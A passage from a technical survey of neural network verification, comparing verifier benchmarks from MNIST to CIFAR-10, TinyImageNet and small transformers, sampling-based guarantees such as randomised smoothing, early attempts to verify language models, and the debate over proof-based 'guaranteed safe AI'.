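These difficulties are a good reason to keep the simple box. Anyone with the image and the value of ε can reconstruct exactly what the proof covers. With a learned generator, they also need the generator's weights and have to trust its training. The box makes results easier to compare too, because an ε of two brightness steps means the same for every network, whereas a δ of 0.2 may mean a slight slant for one generator and a strong one for another. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues accept that box specifications are useful against malicious attacks, where the attacker can choose the worst pattern of changes.

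Defenders of the box also regard it as a minimum test that any robust network should pass. If a change of one brightness step per pixel turns "stop" into "yield", the network has made a mistake that no person would make. This argument works only while ε is small enough for the true label to stay the same, so it doesn't support the large values used on MNIST. The mistake may also never happen on a road, since ordinary camera noise is unlikely to produce the exact pattern that an attack or verifier finds.

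Passing this minimum is fairly weak evidence of robustness to other changes, as the experiments with slanted digits suggest. An ordinary network classified 71.6 per cent of the generated slanted digits correctly. Training on per-pixel attacks raised this to 79.5 per cent, and training on slanted digits raised it to 96.5. The share of images with a proof at a δ of 0.1 rose in the same order, from 62.4 to 73.8 to 86.6 per cent. Per-pixel robustness therefore seems to carry over partly to slanting, but training on the actual change helps much more. A paper that makes claims about road signs should report a small per-pixel ε together with at least one change that occurs on roads. Haze is a sensible first choice, because it adds only one parameter and needs no generator.

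## What the results show about larger models

Results on small images like those in MNIST and GTSRB can establish that a verification method works. They are a poor guide to which method is best on other data, and they give very little reason to expect the method to produce proofs about networks as large as today's language models.

### Whether a method works at all

One correct proof shows that a verification method can work as intended. A digit classifier is convenient for this test because it has the same building blocks as larger image networks and the experiment may take only minutes. A method that proves nothing on MNIST, even at a small ε, is unlikely to do better on harder data.

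Rejecting a verifier because it fails on MNIST can be a mistake if the failure is technical. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) compared eight verifiers on 79 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. One of them, BaDNB, settled only 1,188 of the 2,500 instances from MNIST networks with ReLUs. It never ran out of time or memory on the other 1,312, but stopped with an error, for example because it didn't support the network's structure. On networks for CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, it settled 2,332 of 2,500 instances, more than any other tool.

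### Whether the best tool on digits stays the best

No verifier in the study was best throughout, and the order on MNIST did not hold on CIFAR-10. These are the numbers of instances that each tool settled on ReLU networks, with an ε of 0.012 and an hour per instance:

| Verifier | Processor | MNIST (of 2,500) | CIFAR-10 (of 2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
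| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is zero for the five CPU tools. This is weak evidence of a general rule because it covers only five tools, but it does not support ranking verifiers on MNIST alone.

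Much of the change in the tools' ranking has little to do with the quality of their algorithms. On CIFAR-10, every CPU tool stopped with an error on at least 1,400 instances, so none of them could attempt more than 1,100. nnenum ran out of memory on another 1,024 because it was limited to 3 gigabytes. König and colleagues deliberately used the tools with their default settings, as an outsider would, and ran the CPU tools through the translation program DNNV. Their results are therefore a better guide to what a user can expect from the software than to the underlying methods.

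The reversal is even larger on networks with smooth activation functions. On MNIST sigmoid networks, VeriNet settled 581 of 600 instances and β-CROWN settled 306. On the CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks, VeriNet settled none and β-CROWN settled 538.

A tool that settles few instances in total may still be useful. König and colleagues found that BaBSB, which came last, settled 22 per cent of the MNIST instances that only one CPU tool could settle. They also tried splitting the hour between two tools. VeriNet and nnenum together settled 1,817 MNIST instances, compared with 1,799 for VeriNet alone in the same time. On CIFAR-10, Neurify and VeriNet together settled 963, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

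Rankings can change within MNIST too. At small perturbation sizes, most of the other CPU tools solved more instances than Marabou, but at the largest sizes Marabou matched or overtook them. If a paper compares verifiers at only one ε on one dataset, the winner may therefore depend on which ε and dataset were used.

The 2026 competition provides a newer comparison, with tools that their developers had prepared for the benchmarks. Six tools settled every instance in the benchmark of slanted MNIST digits. The same tools produced very different numbers of proofs on two sets of colour photographs, CIFAR-100 with 100 classes and TinyImageNet with 200:

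| Tool | Slanted digits (72 instances) | CIFAR-100 (200 instances) | TinyImageNet (200 instances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 64 | 127 | 139 |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 125 | 139 |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | 104 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 64 | 88 | 75 |
| n2v | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 64 | 0 | 0 |

Tools with a perfect score on the digits ranged from strong results on photographs to no proofs at all. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weaker tools, because the photograph benchmarks exclude instances that simple bounds could prove. The slanted digits also have only about eight inputs that can change, while a CIFAR-100 image has 3,072. But a researcher who extends a result from digits to photographs overlooks these same differences.

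### From digits to small photographs

Verified accuracy falls steeply once the data become harder than MNIST. For his 2026 benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks with MTL-IBP, a method that combines the worst-case bounds of IBP with training on ordinary attacks. Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and colleagues introduced MTL-IBP in 2024. On MNIST they reported a verified accuracy of about 98 per cent at an ε of 0.1 and about 94 per cent at 0.3, among the best results at the time. The table sets these beside the figures that Ladner and colleagues give for Kaulen's CNN-7 networks:

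| Dataset | ε in brightness steps | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | about 99% | about 98% | |
| MNIST | 76.5 | about 99% | about 94% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The percentages understate the contrast, because MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is tested with by far the largest perturbations. On TinyImageNet, where pixels may change by only one brightness step, the network is provably correct on little more than a quarter of the images.

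Slow verification explains only a small part of the drop. The TinyImageNet network misclassifies 58.8 per cent of the unperturbed images. About another 11 per cent have counterexamples, and 2.4 per cent time out. Eliminating timeouts could therefore raise verified accuracy to 30.2 per cent at most. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to train a network that is both accurate on such images and provably robust.

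Computing time is still a serious problem. Kaulen's full runs covered six networks, the three in the table and a wider version of each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5 per cent) timed out after 1,000 seconds, using almost five weeks of computing time in total. About 70 per cent of the timeouts came from the two CIFAR-10 networks with an ε of two steps. Certified training had already made all six networks easier to verify, so a 5 per cent failure rate is more serious here than it would be for ordinary networks.

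The benchmark contains 60 of these instances, ten per network, with an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leading tools, but no proofs. The benchmark is therefore a much better test of a tool's ability to prove properties than the benchmarks built on digits.

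Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, trained a program to predict timeouts so that those runs can be stopped early. At regular intervals, it estimates the chance of a timeout from the current bounds, the number of undecided ReLUs and the share of cases already proved. If the chance is high enough, it stops the run and records "unknown". This cut running time by 64 per cent on average and left the number of settled instances about the same, so it saves time but doesn't help verifiers handle harder networks.

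The same paper has a good example of how poorly size alone predicts the difficulty of verifying a network. On a network labelled 8×100, presumably eight layers of 100 units, α,β-CROWN needed 41 GPU-hours for 947 instances and left 180 of them unsettled. On a convolutional network labelled "Conv Big", it settled 918 of 929 instances in an hour and a half. Differences in training are a likely explanation, though Kaulen and colleagues note that nobody can yet say in advance what makes an instance hard.

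### What the largest benchmarks give up

Some networks in the 2026 competition are far larger than any digit classifier, so it may look as if verifiers have already outgrown small images. The benchmarks make up for the size in other ways:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Most instances settled by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | from one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
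| Generated road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 178 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

(The last row leaves out ACT, whose 200 proofs on the transformers are doubtful.)

VGG-16, a well-known network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, has 138 million parameters, more than any other network in the competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, with an average time limit of 20 minutes each. This is an achievement, because passing bounds through a network that large takes a lot of memory. But some of the instances change only a single pixel, and 18 are too few to estimate the network's verified accuracy. None of the instances had a counterexample, which suggests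 that all the perturbations were mild.

The road-image and lattice networks have millions of parameters but at most five inputs. Splitting the input box works well with so few inputs, but not with thousands of pixels. On the lattice networks even SobolBox, which only samples and searches, got all 32 answers right.

The vision transformers are tested with all their inputs free to vary, but the networks are small. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, divide the input into pieces and use a step called attention to set how much each piece influences the others. Attention is harder to verify because it multiplies values that all depend on the input, and the product of two such values isn't linear even when each value is. The developers of α,β-CROWN therefore used only two or three layers, with about 70,000 parameters. They also replaced layer normalisation, which rescales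 values by an amount that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training.

One of the two transformers relates four 16 × 16 patches of a 32 × 32 image to one another, and the other relates 16 patches. They classify 59.78 and 62.21 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, well below an ordinary convolutional network. All the instances use an ε of one brightness step.

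Current language models are much larger. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion, some 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 14 million times as many as the vision transformers. Language models also handle inputs of many thousands of tokens (word pieces), while the transformers in the competition handle at most 16 patches. No result on small images supports extrapolating to models this large or inputs this long.

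### Guarantees from sampling

When exact proof isn't feasible, researchers can settle for a guarantee that only requires running the network many times. The best known method for images is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed in a 2019 paper, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method replaces the original classifier with a new one that makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common label.

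Suppose the noise for each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning label to a share p of all noisy copies. If someone moves the original image by a straight-line distance d, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The two clouds overlap, so the winning label can't lose its support all at once. In the worst case, its share after the move is

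Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label stays in the majority as long as this share is above one half, which gives a certified radius of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is about 0.58. The argument doesn't depend on the network's internals, so it works for a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of ImageNet test images as correct and robust at a radius of 0.5.

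The guarantee has several weaknesses. It applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and the smoothed classifier needs many runs for every answer. Nobody can measure p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of a wrong certificate. The radius also covers only tiny changes when every pixel changes at once. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and if all of them change by the same amount, a total distance of 0.5 lets each change by only 0.5/√150,528, or about a third of a brightness step.

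Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, can use a related approach called conformal inference. Suppose a researcher draws 999 random images from a box, and the correct label's smallest lead over any other label is 0.4. If another image is drawn the same way, the chance that its lead is below 0.4 is at most one in 1,000, averaged over repetitions of the whole experiment. Ladner and colleagues note that conformal inference scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

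Such a guarantee helps with chance failures but is nearly useless against an attacker, who doesn't pick inputs at random. Random samples would almost never hit the tiny regions of wrong answers that Zhou and colleagues planted in SoundnessBench. Even without an attacker, rare failures matter in a system that handles enough requests. After a million random tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about three in a million (with 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day, even if those requests resemble the random tests.

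### Small proofs on top of language models

Text causes a problem that images don't have. A pixel can change by one brightness step, but there is no word one step away from "not". One solution is to verify a small classifier that receives its input from a language model. The safeNLP benchmark does this for two safety questions, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human and whether a medical question is risky. Its instances come from the following procedure:

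1. Take a sentence from the dataset and produce variants with the same meaning, by changing characters or words or by having the language model Vicuna rephrase it.
2. Convert every variant into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with the language model Sentence-BERT. The benchmark's embeddings have 30 numbers.
3. Find the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the small classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

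Each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters, fewer than many digit classifiers have. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds each. They proved 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662, so the classifiers failed on 61 per cent of the boxes even though their training had included attacks inside such boxes.

It is unclear how many of those failures matter. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and perhaps a few dozen of its points come from actual sentences, so a counterexample may be a list of numbers that no sentence produces. The proofs can also miss real questions, because a user may phrase one in a way that nobody generated and whose embedding lies outside the box. They also assume that the embedding is reliable. If Sentence-BERT places a dangerous question among harmless ones, the verified classifier will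 treat it as harmless. The benchmark paper sensibly suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models, but the proof covers only the filter's last step.

Researchers have started trying to verify language models directly. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking, a standard technique for hardware and software, to the text that a model generates. PCTL is a logic for statements such as "the probability of a banned word within the next ten tokens is below 1 per cent". An exact check must follow every possible continuation, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ continuations of length ten. Considering only the three most probable tokens at each step reduces this to 59,049, which is manageable, but the result then ignores less likely continuations. It also applies to only one prompt.

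*ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper from the developers of NeuralSAT, is about an abstract domain for large GPT models, which is a way to represent whole sets of values as they pass through the layers. Bounds of this kind worked for small ReLU networks long before they worked for large ones, so a good representation might matter a lot. But even with tight bounds, it would still be unclear what to prove, since "the label stays the same" has no obvious equivalent for a model that writes essays.

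In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues took a different approach. They worked out how a very small transformer does its task, then used that knowledge to shorten the proof of its accuracy. The transformer has a single layer and picks the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. This quickly becomes impossible with a longer list or a larger range of numbers.

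The shorter proofs use the fact that the transformer pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can then bound how strongly attention prefers larger numbers and how reliably the copying works, without running the transformer on every combination of numbers. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but among proofs of the same length, those based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was the parts of the weights with no apparent structure. Each part adds only a little error in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst case, in which all the errors add up, and the total can make the guarantee useless. This problem would presumably be much worse in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

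### The dispute over proof as a route to AI safety

Some researchers nevertheless think that proof should be central to making powerful AI safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues describe a system with three components. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. A large AI system could design a small controller or write a program, and the verifier could check that product instead of proving something about the weights of a giant network.

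If so, the gap between MNIST networks and language models matters less than it seems, because the thing being verified can stay small. One benchmark in the 2026 competition is a small-scale example. It pairs a neural controller for a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane with a second function, comparable to stored energy. The verifier has to prove that this function's value keeps falling, so that the drone settles. The combined network has 275 parameters and six inputs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck resolved all 80 instances, 68 of them with proofs.

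The same example illustrates the main objection. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, also from 2024, that a proof can only be about a mathematical model, and that nobody can model or measure the physical world precisely enough to get strong guarantees about the threats people worry about most. The world model in the drone benchmark is a small neural network that imitates the drone's physics. The 68 proofs are about that imitation, which doesn't include gusts of wind or worn propellers.

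Nora Ammann answered Dickson and other critics in 2025, in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every guarantee depends on the world model but doesn't think this makes the guarantees worthless. Engineers also use simplified models to design bridges, and they add safety margins for what the models leave out. A world model can likewise allow for a range of possible winds instead of predicting the exact wind. She also expects the approach to suit well-defined technical tasks better than open-ended conversation.

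Ammann's reply is convincing for drones and power grids, where engineers have good models and know roughly how large the models' errors can be. It is much less convincing for a system that talks to people, because nobody has a model of how a conversation might lead to harm, let alone a reliable margin of error. The MNIST results favour Dickson on this point. Researchers chose the simplest specification they could think of for 28 × 28 pictures of digits, yet at an ε of 0.4 a network could meet it only by misreading some of them.
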